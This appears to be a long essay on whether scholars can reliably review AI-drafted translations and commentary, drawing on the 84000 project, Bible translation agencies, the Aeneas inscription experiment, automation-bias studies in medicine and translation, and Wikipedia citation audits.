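84000's most interesting argument is that if machines do the translating, eventually nobody will be able to check them. Translating builds the knowledge of grammar, vocabulary and commentaries that a person needs to judge a translation. In its paper, 84000 warns that these skills will rapidly waste away if machines take over the work.

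Recent experiments support part of this. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people solved fraction problems. The researchers gave 191 of them, chosen at random, an assistant that already had each answer, then removed it without warning for the last three problems. On those problems, they did worse and were less persistent than the people who had never had help.

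*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar gap with logic puzzles. Participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, 11% fewer than the 3.86 solved by those who hadn't asked. But participants chose whether to ask, so the gap may exist because weaker solvers asked more often.

How people use the assistant seems to make a large difference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial in which software engineers learned a new programming library. Those with AI didn't finish significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards. In another trial, with 211 participants, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, with the gains mainly among people who asked it to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they worked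 alone. Across further trials with 1,222 participants, probably including the fraction experiment, the harm was concentrated among people who asked for solutions rather than hints.

This pattern fits 84000's rule quite well, since asking for a word-by-word breakdown of a Sanskrit sentence is close to asking for an explanation, and asking for a finished translation is close to asking for the solution. The comparison is imperfect because the participants chose how to use the assistant, and the better learners may have chosen better ways to use it.

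None of these experiments followed experienced translators for the years it would take to confirm that their skills decline. A scholar who has read Tibetan for thirty years seems unlikely to lose it by editing drafts. The risk is greater for students who never have to produce their own translation.

Lower pay for editing could make this worse. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that clients treat correcting a machine's work as easy and pay less for it, although finding a mistake in fluent text can take more care than translating from scratch. Translators spend time on repairs that they once spent practising their craft. The paper is an argument about freelancers and has little data of its own, but some translators share its concern. Several of the 19 professionals interviewed for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) said that the new tools were encroaching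 on the human side of translation and on the process of verifying it.

Jang replies that AI drafting promotes translators from writing drafts to evaluating them. But he also says they first need experience of good manual translation, because the ability to spot subtle errors builds on it. In its guidance, SIL similarly prefers teams that have already translated at least one book by hand. Both accept much of 84000's argument. Their approach solves the problem for the present team, whose members learned on the New Testament, but doesn't settle how the next team will learn.

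That step may already be getting shorter. For languages with little or no translated scripture, Wycliffe Global Alliance describes a method in which local speakers translate 8,000 selected sentences in an app, and a model then learns to draft from them. The New Testament has about that many verses, but people who translate separate sentences don't practise following an argument through a chapter. Jones already sees a lack of training in critical thinking as the main obstacle to faster translation. He describes an experienced Indonesian team that had a good handbook on Psalms but almost never changed their translation because of it. Editing a fluent draft would require even more of the judgement that the team had had little chance to develop.

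Review can also be taught directly. Jones trains new consultants by having them watch a gospel being checked, lead the discussion of a few simple passages, and then do most of a check with another team while he observes. A publisher using AI drafts could train scholars the same way, and have them translate some passages unaided before they see the machine's version. This takes time, so a publisher in a hurry would probably be tempted to skip it.

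### Who answers for the translation

84000 also holds that a trustworthy text needs someone who made it knowingly and accepts responsibility for it, and that a model's output has no such person. This is true of raw output, but a person can take responsibility for a machine draft after checking it, as Nataf did for the Kli Yakar. The argument therefore rules out publishing a draft that nobody has taken responsibility for, but it doesn't show that a person must write the first version.

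United Bible Societies applies its quality checks first to the people and their methods, then to the text. A consultant can check just a sample of verses because trusted translators wrote all of them, working from the source. If those translators instead edited a machine's draft, their record as translators is weaker evidence about the verses the consultant doesn't read. An agency that adopts AI drafts but continues to spot-check them has therefore lowered its standard of review, even if its written policy is the same.

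United Bible Societies avoids this by requiring translation to begin with local people engaging with the source text. It won't even adapt a finished translation from a related language, though Jones thinks doing so could save years. An agency that wants AI drafts could have its consultants check every verse of the first few books, count the errors the editors missed, and go back to sampling only if the count is low.

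### The cost of waiting

Readers also lose something when a text stays untranslated. Dekker reports that in June 2025, speakers of 2,660 languages had inadequate access to scripture, and another 686 groups had no scripture and no translation under way. Finishing the Task's *God's Word Is Reaching More People Than Ever Before* reports that by 2026 just over 500 languages were still waiting for work to begin, down from more than 5,000 in 1999. If careful drafting takes ten more years, the parents of believers in those communities may never hear the text in their own language. *More Than Machines* warns that AI could damage relationships within translation projects, but accepts that AI can bring people a thoroughly reviewed translation sooner.

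However, Scripture Forge helps least in languages with little or no translated scripture, where the need is greatest, because it has to learn from text that somebody has already translated. It mainly benefits communities that have a New Testament and want the Old. According to Wycliffe Global Alliance, some translation teams in these communities had thought the Old Testament too big to attempt until they saw a machine draft of Genesis. For those teams, the alternative to an AI draft may have been no Old Testament translation at all.

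84000 still has 30% of the Kangyur and nearly all of the Tengyur to translate. Keeping to human drafts seems right for the rest of the Kangyur, because trained translators have already done most of the collection and Buddhists treat it as scripture. The case is weaker for the Tengyur, where requiring human drafts could delay thousands of treatises by decades while readers turn to chatbots.

84000 reviews its policy every year and could test it on a few Tengyur texts. Some scholars would translate passages by hand and others would edit AI drafts of the same passages. Another scholar, who didn't know which was which, would count the errors in both. If the edited drafts were as accurate and took half the time, the remaining objection would be the loss of skill, which 84000 could address by having its trainees keep translating by hand.

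## The Aeneas experiment, in which historians worked with a model's suggestions

84000 could test its rule by comparing scholars' work on the same texts with and without a machine's help. In July 2025, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities published a similar experiment in Nature, in which 23 historians worked on damaged Latin inscriptions, first alone and then with help from a model called Aeneas. The team had an answer to compare each attempt with, so it could count the mistakes, which nobody did for the Kli Yakar.

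*Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks* (Assael et al., 2025) reports that historians working with Aeneas did better than historians alone or the model alone on two of the three tasks. This is strong evidence that scholars can improve on a machine's suggestions. It applies only partly to commentary, because filling a gap in an inscription is a much narrower task than checking a page of prose.

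### What Aeneas does with a broken stone

To work out what a damaged inscription said, a historian looks for parallels, which are other inscriptions with similar wording or purpose. Finding them by hand can take weeks or months, according to Technology Magazine's *Meet Aeneas, Google DeepMind's AI For Decoding Ancient Texts*.

A user types in the surviving text of an inscription, and Aeneas suggests the missing letters, a date and a place of origin among 62 Roman provinces. It also lists parallels from a collection of about 176,000 inscriptions. Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) explains that the model turns each inscription into a vector, much as the Pali researchers did with translations. The vectors also reflect when and where a text was written, so two inscriptions can have similar vectors even if they share few words.

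The model ranks its suggested restorations. For gaps of up to ten letters, the correct one is among the top twenty 73% of the time, or 58% when the length of the gap is unknown. A historian can often pick it out of the list, but the list is little use to someone who doesn't know Latin.

One of the paper's examples is an altar from Mainz, which an official named Lucius Maiorius Cogitatus dedicated in AD 211 to a group of goddesses and "the guardian of this place". The stone is complete, so the team removed two words, *loci pro* ("of the place, for"), and asked Aeneas to restore them. A hostile blog post, *The emperor's new clothes* (2025), points out that the model's first suggestion had no word for "of the place" and that its second was correct. The post calls this a poor result. It would be poor if the first suggestion were published without review, but it seems fine for a list that a Latinist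 will choose from.

### How the team ran the test

The participants ranged from master's students to professors and worked under a time limit, according to Evans (2025) in *AI for the ancient world*. The team took 60 inscriptions from the set reserved for testing the model and hid part of the text. The historians first did each task unaided, then tried again with either the model's parallels or both its parallels and its predictions.

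The team scored restorations by character error rate, which is the number of letters someone would have to change, add or delete to get the true text, divided by the length of the true text. They marked each guess at a province as right or wrong. For dates, they measured how many years a guess fell outside the range that historians had already given the inscription. If historians had dated a stone to between 100 and 150, a guess of 163 would be 13 years out.

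The missing letters are a more reliable test than the dates, because the team had the complete text and knew exactly what it had removed. Some inscriptions name the year, as the Mainz altar does, but many dates are scholars' estimates, so a good dating score partly reflects agreement with earlier scholars.

### Better than the model at letters, but not at dates

Predicting the Past's *Aeneas* reports that the historians working alone had a character error rate of 39.0%, chose the right province 27.0% of the time and missed the date by 31.3 years on average. With the model's predictions, their character error rate fell to 21%, or from about four wrong letters in ten to two. ZME Science reports that this was better than the model's rate alone.

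The historians also identified provinces most accurately with the model's help. The 27% they got right without it is better than it sounds, since a random guess among 62 provinces would be right less than 2% of the time and, as Evans notes, most scholars specialise in particular regions. In Google DeepMind's general tests, the model alone gets 72% of provinces right.

The historians' dates became much more accurate when they used the model's material, but they were no better than the model's own. The Debrief's *Meet Aeneas, the AI Archaeologist* gives an average error of 14 years for historians using the model's material and 13 for the model alone. The one-year difference is too small to show that the historians made the dates worse, but a publisher who needed only dates could have used the model without them.

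The likely reason is that a historian can test a restoration against Latin grammar, the sense of the sentence and the space on the stone. A date is much harder to test unless the text names a consul or an emperor. A historian whose own estimate is off by 30 years has no good way to notice that the model's is off by 20. Reviewers can improve a draft only if they can tell its good parts from its bad ones, and expertise in the general subject may not be enough for that.

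The experiment may overstate how much Aeneas would help a specialist. The historians worked under a time limit and, presumably, often outside their own region, whereas a specialist with a month to spend would make fewer mistakes unaided. They had also attempted each task once before, so part of the gain may come from a second look. But scholars who review commentary for publishers are usually in a hurry too, so the time limit makes the test more realistic for them.

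Ithaca, an earlier model for Greek inscriptions, gave a similar result. It raised historians' restoration accuracy from 25% to 72%, according to *Towards an Armenian Epigraphic Corpus* (2026). Largely the same team built both models, so this does not independently confirm the Aeneas result.

### The letters that matter most

A character error rate counts every letter equally, but some letters matter far more to a historian. Jason Colavito, a writer who tested Aeneas for The Debrief, gave it about two-thirds of a first-century inscription from Germany. Aeneas got the style, approximate date and common words right, but its names and numbers were "not even close".

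One would expect this from a model that learns which letters usually go together. According to the hostile blog post, the word *salute* ("health") appears 2,976 times in a large database of inscriptions, and *pro* ("for") comes before it in 2,920 of those cases. Anyone can restore a missing *pro* in that formula, but the formula doesn't reveal the name of the man who paid for the altar.

Suppose a stone has lost 40 letters, 32 from a standard formula and 8 from a name. A model that restores the formula perfectly but gets every letter of the name wrong has a character error rate of 20%. That is slightly better than the historians' average with Aeneas, but anyone who used the restored name as evidence might be describing a person who never existed. Similarly, most of a commentary note can be routine background while the one claim a reader will repeat is wrong.

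Evans thinks restoration is probably the least useful of the model's abilities for research, because a plausible guess can mislead unwary readers whether a person or a machine makes it. He sees more value in the parallels it finds.

### Evidence the historian can open

In 90% of cases, the historians found the parallels useful as starting points for research. One said they "completely changed my perception of the inscription". For the Mainz altar, the model's top parallel was another altar from nearby, which an official of the same rank dedicated in AD 197. The two stones honour the same goddesses, use nearly the same words and give the same day of the year.

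A historian who sees the second altar can check the model's answer against it in a few minutes. If the model had answered only "Germania Superior, about 214", the historian would have had to accept the answer or repeat the whole search. Useful review depends on evidence like this, which lets the reviewer test an answer with much less work than finding it from scratch.

Some of the commentary projects already let reviewers see the sources behind a text. In Sefaria's Pirkei Avot guide, clicking on a summary opens the commentary it is based on. To check a paragraph without sources, a reviewer has to redo the research. *Legible at Last* describes a similar approach for the oracle bones of ancient China, where about 3,000 characters remain undeciphered. AlphaOracle attaches a report to each reading it proposes, with evidence from the character's shape, the rest of the inscription and later classical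 literature. Because no one knows the correct readings of those characters, scholars can judge a proposed reading only by its evidence.

Parallels can also mislead. The same network makes the predictions and selects the parallels, so if it wrongly attributes a stone from Gaul to Spain, it may well retrieve real Spanish stones that seem to confirm the mistake. A historian could verify every one of these parallels and still miss the error, because the Gaulish ones would not be shown. A careful reviewer therefore has to search for other parallels independently. Evans adds that reviewers should check the model's material against standard references and, where possible, images or the original stones.

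The 90% figure is also the historians' own opinion, which could be wrong, just as the translators in the highlighting experiment misjudged their tool. But the lower error rates make the historians' enthusiasm easier to believe.

### Whether the extra confidence was justified

Aeneas raised the historians' confidence in key tasks by 44%. Their restoration errors fell by 46% and their dating errors by about 55%, so on average they had good reason to feel surer. (The similar percentages don't mean that confidence rose by the right amount, because confidence and errors are on different scales.)

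Higher average accuracy and confidence can hide a serious problem, however, because historians may also become more confident in wrong answers. Suppose a historian working alone assigns three of ten stones to the right province. With the model's help, they correct five mistakes but change one right answer to a wrong one, which leaves seven right. If their confidence rises equally on all ten, both averages improve, but the historian is now more confident in three wrong answers, including one for a stone they had assigned correctly before they saw the model's suggestion.

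Unlike results from experiments that deliberately show people wrong suggestions, the headline results don't separate cases where the model was right from cases where it was wrong. The dating results do suggest how well the historians corrected the model, if they could see its dates. Copying every date would have left them 13 years out on average, and catching many of the worst ones without spoiling good ones would have reduced that error. They were 14 years out, so any improvements they made to the model's dates were cancelled out by changes for the worse. For restoration, their corrections clearly did more good than harm.

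### From a gap in a stone to a note on a verse

Claims in a commentary can rarely be checked against a known answer, as restorations can when the missing letters were hidden for a test. Inscriptions with real damage often have no known answer either. *Apollo Restore* (2026), which describes a newer model for restoring historical Greek, includes a broken building inscription from Roman Cyprus. The editor restored one phrase as "they erected it from their own means". The model's first suggestion was "they erected it in year", which the paper calls plausible, and its second matched the editor's. The editor's restoration is also a guess, so scoring the model against it would count the first suggestion as an error even though it might be correct.

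Epigraphers (scholars of inscriptions) print restored letters in square brackets so readers can see which letters are on the stone and which are an editor's guess. Publishers of machine-written notes could mark unchecked claims in the same way, instead of putting one symbol on a whole page as Sefaria does.

The team also tested Aeneas on the disputed date of the Res Gestae, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements. Its predicted dates had a small peak at 10 to 1 BC and a larger one at AD 10 to 20, matching the two main theories. In Science News' *AI reveals new details about a famous Latin inscription*, the study's co-leader Thea Sommerschield says this match supports using the model for such tasks. A model that shows both sides of a dispute is more useful to a reviewer than one that gives a single answer. But Aeneas learned its dates from historians, so its agreement with them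 doesn't help much in deciding which theory is right.

The historians also committed to an answer before they saw the model's, whereas Nataf and most editors of AI drafts start from the draft. A publisher could copy this by asking reviewers to list the main readings of a disputed verse before they open the note. This would take a few minutes and might reveal that the note omits a school of thought, which is hard to notice when reading fluent prose.

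The questions were narrow as well. "Which province?" has one short answer, while a note on a single verse may contain half a dozen claims. An editor can break some of this into smaller questions, such as whether the note represents a medieval commentator correctly, and check each against its source, but it is harder to do this when judging whether the note gives a fair account of a dispute.

Roman inscriptions suit a model unusually well because so many of them repeat the same formulas. Technology Magazine reports that Anne Rogerson, a Latinist at the University of Sydney, suggests Aeneas may be less useful for unique texts or for periods from which little survives. The same limitation may apply to an original commentator like Luntschitz, who is worth translating largely because he doesn't write to a formula.

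In 2026 the team connected Aeneas and Ithaca to Google's Gemini, so historians can now question the models in ordinary language. Durham University (2026) says the researchers tried this on a curse tablet from Bath, the Mainz altar and lead tablets from Dodona in Greece. On the Bath tablet, a woman named Basilia curses whoever stole her silver ring. *Conversing with antiquity* (Sommerschield, Tsangalidou and Assael) says that the system's explanation of the tablet's date and origin "begins to resemble a piece of epigraphic commentary".

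An explanation like that is much closer to what publishers ask scholars to review. But these are demonstrations by the tool's makers, and they don't measure how many errors a historian would find in the explanations. Nobody appears to have independently repeated the 2025 experiment.

Small errors in writing about Aeneas suggest that reviewers of such prose would miss some details. The caption of the photograph beside Basilia's case describes a different curse, over the theft of Vilbia. *Conversing with antiquity* gives the Mainz altar the catalogue number 6665 and the hostile blog post gives it 6667, so one of them is probably wrong. The same post complains that two references in the Nature paper are garbled.

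## Experiments in which the machine's suggestion is wrong

Other researchers have measured how often experts accept bad suggestions, which the Aeneas results don't show. They show experts wrong suggestions, usually mixed with correct ones, and count how many of the wrong ones the experts accept. Because the researchers know where every error is, they can calculate the detection rate, which publishers hardly ever report.

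Records of ordinary editing are a poor substitute for these experiments. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports on 960 visit notes that software drafted and doctors could correct. The doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. One doctor changed 1.9% of the words on average and another changed 69.3%. The records don't show whether an untouched note needed no changes or the doctor signed it without reading it.

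### Radiologists and a made-up AI

Researchers first described automation bias, the readiness to accept a machine's mistakes, in aviation. In a much-cited medical experiment from 2023, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score for how suspicious the image looked. The radiologists believed that the scores came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the scores themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

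| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the experts did much better than the novices but still misread more than half of the images. A publisher that watched its reviewers work only on correct passages therefore couldn't tell the experts from the novices.

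The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, which gives these figures, warns against applying them directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The table also compares wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of each gap comes from losing a useful hint. But wrong advice can also lower accuracy below its usual level, as it did in a study of 223 healthcare professionals cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

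A later mammography study suggests how this happens. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was nothing to find. Readers also spent less time looking at those cancers, and probably missed some because they had searched less. This is worrying for triage, where an unflagged passage likewise signals to the reviewer that there is nothing to find.

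Other experts have done much better. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists worked with a real model that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. In 12 of those 120, adopting the model's error did harm by the study's strict definition. The pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors, because they may also have made some mistakes that they would have made anyway.

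### When there is little to find

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target, in a task modelled on baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts this experiment and lists others that found the same effect with mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards.

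Haste may partly explain why people miss rare targets, because those who keep answering "nothing there" begin to answer too soon. Their attention also drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the missed rare targets to mind wandering.

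Nobody appears to have tested whether the same thing happens with commentary. If it does, the remaining errors will become harder to catch as drafts improve. They will probably be subtler too, since better models make fewer obvious mistakes.

A better draft can still end up with fewer errors after review, even if the reviewer misses a larger share of them. Suppose Wolfe's miss rates applied to a commentary of 10,000 passages. If half the passages in the draft had errors, the reviewer would miss 7% of them, leaving 350. If only 1% had errors, the reviewer would miss 30% of them, leaving 30. But a publisher who measured the miss rate on the worse draft and assumed it held for the better one would expect only 7 errors to remain, less than a quarter of the real number.

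### Doctors with training in AI

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's advice on each. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that half of them received the model's advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

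Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with sound advice averaged 84.9% and those with flawed advice 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the harm was confined to those, scores on them fell by about 28 points. The course evidently wasn't enough to protect the physicians, although the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

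### Sources that only seem to support the answer

An obvious defence is to make the model cite its sources and have the expert read them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works, using real mistakes made by a model. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw the model's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and decided whether to change their own answer.

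The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The table covers cases in which only the physician or only the model was right at first.

| Case | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong: physician switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
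| Model wrong, physician right: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When the machine suggested a wrong answer, physicians who saw no support for it nearly always kept their own. But when physicians thought a passage did support it, they gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. No passage can truly support a wrong answer, and Chanda and colleagues suggest that readers mistook a source about the right disease or drug for one that proved the answer correct.

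A scholar reviewing commentary could easily do the same. In the invented example of the governor and the granary, Oren's remark is about this line but concerns the price of grain. A reviewer who opens Oren, finds the line and sees grain mentioned may think the check is done.

The 35% is imprecise, with a 95% range from 17% to 53%. The sources also may not have caused the switching, because the physicians saw the model's answer before they read the passages, and those it had already persuaded may have seen support that wasn't there. A few of the official exam answers could also be wrong, which would matter with only 23 cases. The model, Llama-4 Scout, is well behind today's best, though that affects how often it errs more than how people read its citations.

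As an easy precaution, a publisher could change the order of reading by showing the scholar the cited source first, asking for a one-line summary of it, and only then showing the note. The study didn't test this, but it would stop the note from influencing how the scholar reads the source.

### Whether the person improves on the machine

Even with help, the physicians in that study were no more accurate than the model alone. This is common. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

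Martech Zone gives the size of the gap as 0.23 standard deviations, which is fairly small. Its article misreads the study in claiming that the combination did worse than "either working alone", because a person with AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than a person without it.

MIT Sloan (2024) reports that combinations of people and AI often fell short in decision-making tasks and showed more promise in creative ones. They also did better where people alone outperformed the AI. Where the AI was stronger, giving a person the final decision tended to make the results worse. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

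Reviewing commentary involves both creating content, such as rewriting a stiff paragraph, and making decisions, such as judging whether Rashi held a particular view. A scholar could therefore improve the prose throughout and still make the commentary slightly less accurate in areas where the model is more reliable than the scholar.

The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, before any current model existed, but more recent medical trials have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2024 trial in which access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to physicians' diagnostic reasoning, and a 2025 trial in which physicians with access made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, AI advice helped as both a first and a second opinion. None of the three showed that physicians with AI reliably beat AI alone.

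These results are not a good argument for removing the scholar from review, because the physicians had to choose an answer to every question, whereas a reviewer can leave most of a draft alone. A reviewer who changes a claim only after finding evidence against it in a source will seldom make the draft worse. The results do count against letting reviewers rewrite facts from memory.

### Translators and planted errors

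Translators' work is closer to what scholars do for a publisher like Sefaria. In *Smarter edits?* (van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues, 2026), eight professional translators corrected Dutch translations of English news and medical texts. A language model had written the translations, and the researchers had added two serious errors to each 200-word text, for instance by negating a statement or leaving out something important.

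Working without help, the translators fixed 62.5% of the serious errors planted in the text, even though they had the English in front of them, no time limit and typically more than ten years' experience. They fixed about 91% when the text had suspicious words highlighted, and 84% when it also had suggested corrections. The difference between those last two figures may be due to chance.

The paper gives 128 chances to fix an error in each condition, but its design implies 32, and these percentages fit that number. With 32 chances, the true rate behind the 62.5% could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 77%.

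The 91% is also a ceiling, because the researchers marked by hand the planted errors that the checking programs had missed. One program had marked only 11 of the 16 and the other only 10. If a publisher relied on the better program alone, and translators fixed 91% of the marked errors and 62.5% of the unmarked ones, they would fix about 82% overall. They might read unmarked text less carefully, as the radiologists did with images that the AI had cleared. But even if they missed nearly every unmarked error, they would still fix about 62%, the same as with no highlights. So imperfect highlights seem well worth having for serious errors.

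The highlights made no measurable difference to speed or overall quality. Three of the eight translators thought the highlights slowed them down, mainly because they had to deal with false ones. In the larger experiment by Sarti and colleagues, the effect on time depended on the text. Two-thirds of the translators with highlights took up to twice as long on medical abstracts, and two-thirds were up to three times faster on social media posts. Commentary is more like the abstracts, since both are full of terms that a careful editor has to look up.

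As in that experiment, the translators misjudged how much their tools helped. Five of the eight said highlights made no difference to the errors they found. Seven said the suggested corrections had helped them find errors, although they fixed no more errors with the corrections than with highlights alone.

### Which remedies work, and what they cost

Highlighting a model's uncertainty has the best recent support. In one version, Sarti and colleagues ran the translation model ten times with random parts switched off, then highlighted the words whose probabilities varied most. These highlights covered all 13 planted errors in both languages.

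A trial with physicians tested a warning about whole answers instead of single words. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put serious errors into the advice for three of them. Some physicians also saw a note on ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the advice, with a 95% range from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the note from that of the traffic light.

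Both tests probably overstate how well the software detects errors, because the researchers planted the errors instead of using mistakes the models had made themselves. A translation model is likely to assign low confidence to a word it would never have chosen, and three other models can probably detect a wrong diagnosis that a researcher inserted. When a model misses a biblical allusion, its output may show no sign of uncertainty, and other models may miss the allusion too. The traffic light would then be green, and a reviewer who trusted it might do worse than one who had no light.

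Planting errors and telling people which ones they missed has worked in the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group to help people find rare targets. Making people respond more slowly and having two people search together didn't work. The only method that worked was giving people short bursts of searches in which targets were common and telling them whether they had been right. These bursts also made them report more targets that weren't there.

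False alarms add up quickly when errors are rare. If 100 of a commentary's 10,000 passages contain errors, and this kind of training raises the detection rate from 70% to 90%, the scholar finds 20 more errors. If the training also raises the share of sound passages that the scholar questions from 1% to 3%, it adds 198 false alarms, about ten for every extra error found. A publisher could probably accept that, since most false alarms take a few minutes to check against the source, whereas a false alarm in breast screening can mean calling back a healthy woman.

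*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that, in simulated screening, inserting test images did not improve detection over double screening, in which two people check the images. A publisher that can afford a second reader may therefore gain little from planting errors to train reviewers.

The benefit of judging before seeing the suggestion is harder to assess. The physicians who rated the model's sources had all answered first, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model contradicted. That is better than blind acceptance, but no comparison group saw the model's answer first. In the 2026 trial that *AI Consilium* summarises, advice helped whether people saw it before or after answering. Answering first takes more time, but it leaves a record of the scholar's opinion, so a publisher can see when the draft changed it.

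Having the model give reasons doesn't seem to help. *AI Consilium* cites one study in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice, and another in which explanations made physicians agree more often even though some contained errors. Requiring the reviewer to give reasons is more promising in principle. Dratsch told RSNA that making people feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias, but the mammography experiment didn't test this. The closest test is probably the requirement that physicians rate every source before changing an answer. It didn't prevent the 15 switches to wrong answers that seemed to be supported, perhaps because ticking "supports" is easier than writing down which words prove the claim.

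It is a reasonable guess that shorter sessions would help. If mind-wandering causes most misses of rare targets, a scholar who stops after an hour should miss fewer than one who continues all afternoon. Dewis and colleagues compared rare and common targets but did not compare sessions of different lengths, so their work doesn't show when a session becomes too long. Breaks take little time, and a publisher could compare the number of corrections a scholar makes early and late in the day.

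### How far the results apply to commentary

The translation experiments carry over best, at least to translated commentary, because the reviewers were professionals with the source beside the draft and the errors were in running prose. A scholar who works on one book for months may be more careful than a freelancer with a news story. But a lost negation in modern English is easier to spot than a missed pun in seventeenth-century Hebrew, so unaided scholars may well detect fewer than 62.5% of the harder errors.

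The dermatology study is the best guide for notes that cite sources. Software had already highlighted the relevant sentences in each passage for the physicians, whereas a scholar may have to search several volumes for the right line. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check, which suggests that scholars in a hurry would accept more unsupported notes than the physicians did.

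Doctors' notes also resemble commentary in that one page contains many claims. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts such notes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed drafts made by speech recognition. But a doctor who has just seen the patient remembers what happened, whereas no scholar was present when Luntschitz wrote. The review adds that omissions may be especially hard to find, even for doctors.

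The diagnosis experiments apply least to disputed passages. The researchers could mark each diagnosis right or wrong, but a note that presents one school's reading as the only one may contain nothing they could mark wrong. None of these experiments measured how often experts accept such a note.

The visual search tasks are even less like reading, although the comparison is still of some use. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older studies of attention used signals that vanished, whereas a radiologist can look at an image for as long as necessary. A reader can do the same with a page. But someone searching for a weapon knows roughly what it looks like, while a reviewer has to look for several kinds of error at once.

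Errors were also far more common in most of these experiments than in a good draft. Thirty percent of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong, as was half of the advice that the misled physicians received. The judges in the Pali study found major errors in only about 0.5% of GPT-5.5's translations. If readers of commentary are more likely to miss errors when they are rare, as people searching images are with rare targets, scholars will miss a larger share of errors than these experiments suggest.

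A publisher could estimate how many errors a scholar misses by planting errors in its own drafts. Forty would be enough for a rough figure. If the scholar finds 30 of them, the detection rate is about 75%. If the same scholar also finds 90 real errors, the draft probably contained about 120 real errors, of which 30 remain, with a plausible range from 15 to 60. This takes only one reader, unlike the method of comparing two readers' lists, but the planted errors have to be as hard to find as the real ones. The publisher should therefore include lost allusions and citations that don't support the text, as well as lost negations. It would also need a list of all forty so that, before publication, it could remove the ten the scholar missed.

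## Wikipedia and citations that do not support the text

To plant realistic errors, a publisher needs to know which errors models make. Wikipedia is a good place to look because several groups have checked the sources cited in its machine-written text and published what they found. Publishers of commentary seldom record such checks. The Wikipedia reviewers were nonprofit staff, paid contractors and volunteers, so this wasn't scholarly review, although some of them have academic training. One is Ian Ramjohn, an ecologist who used to teach at American universities, according to Scientific American's *Wikipedia at 25*.

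Encyclopedia articles are fairly similar to the background notes in a commentary, because both are largely short factual claims with citations. They are less like the commentary's interpretation, because a Wikipedia claim has to appear in its source, while a commentator may cite a source and then argue beyond it.

### The audit of 178 articles

Ramjohn works for Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps university classes write Wikipedia articles as coursework. According to its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026), the nonprofit's programs bring in about 19% of all new active editors on English Wikipedia. In the first half of 2025, its staff noticed more and more text that looked like a chatbot's, with bold words and bulleted lists in odd places. Other editors can easily fix formatting, so the staff mainly wanted to know whether the facts were right.

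Sage Ross, the chief technology officer, ran all 3,078 new articles that the programs had produced since 2022 through Pangram, software that estimates whether a model wrote a text. It flagged 178, about 6%, and none from before the release of ChatGPT. About half of the staff then spent a month in the summer of 2025 reviewing the flagged articles.

Invented sources were the expected problem, but only 7% of the flagged articles, or about 12, had any. More than two-thirds, at least 119, failed verification, meaning they cited real and relevant sources for claims those sources didn't contain. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this fault.

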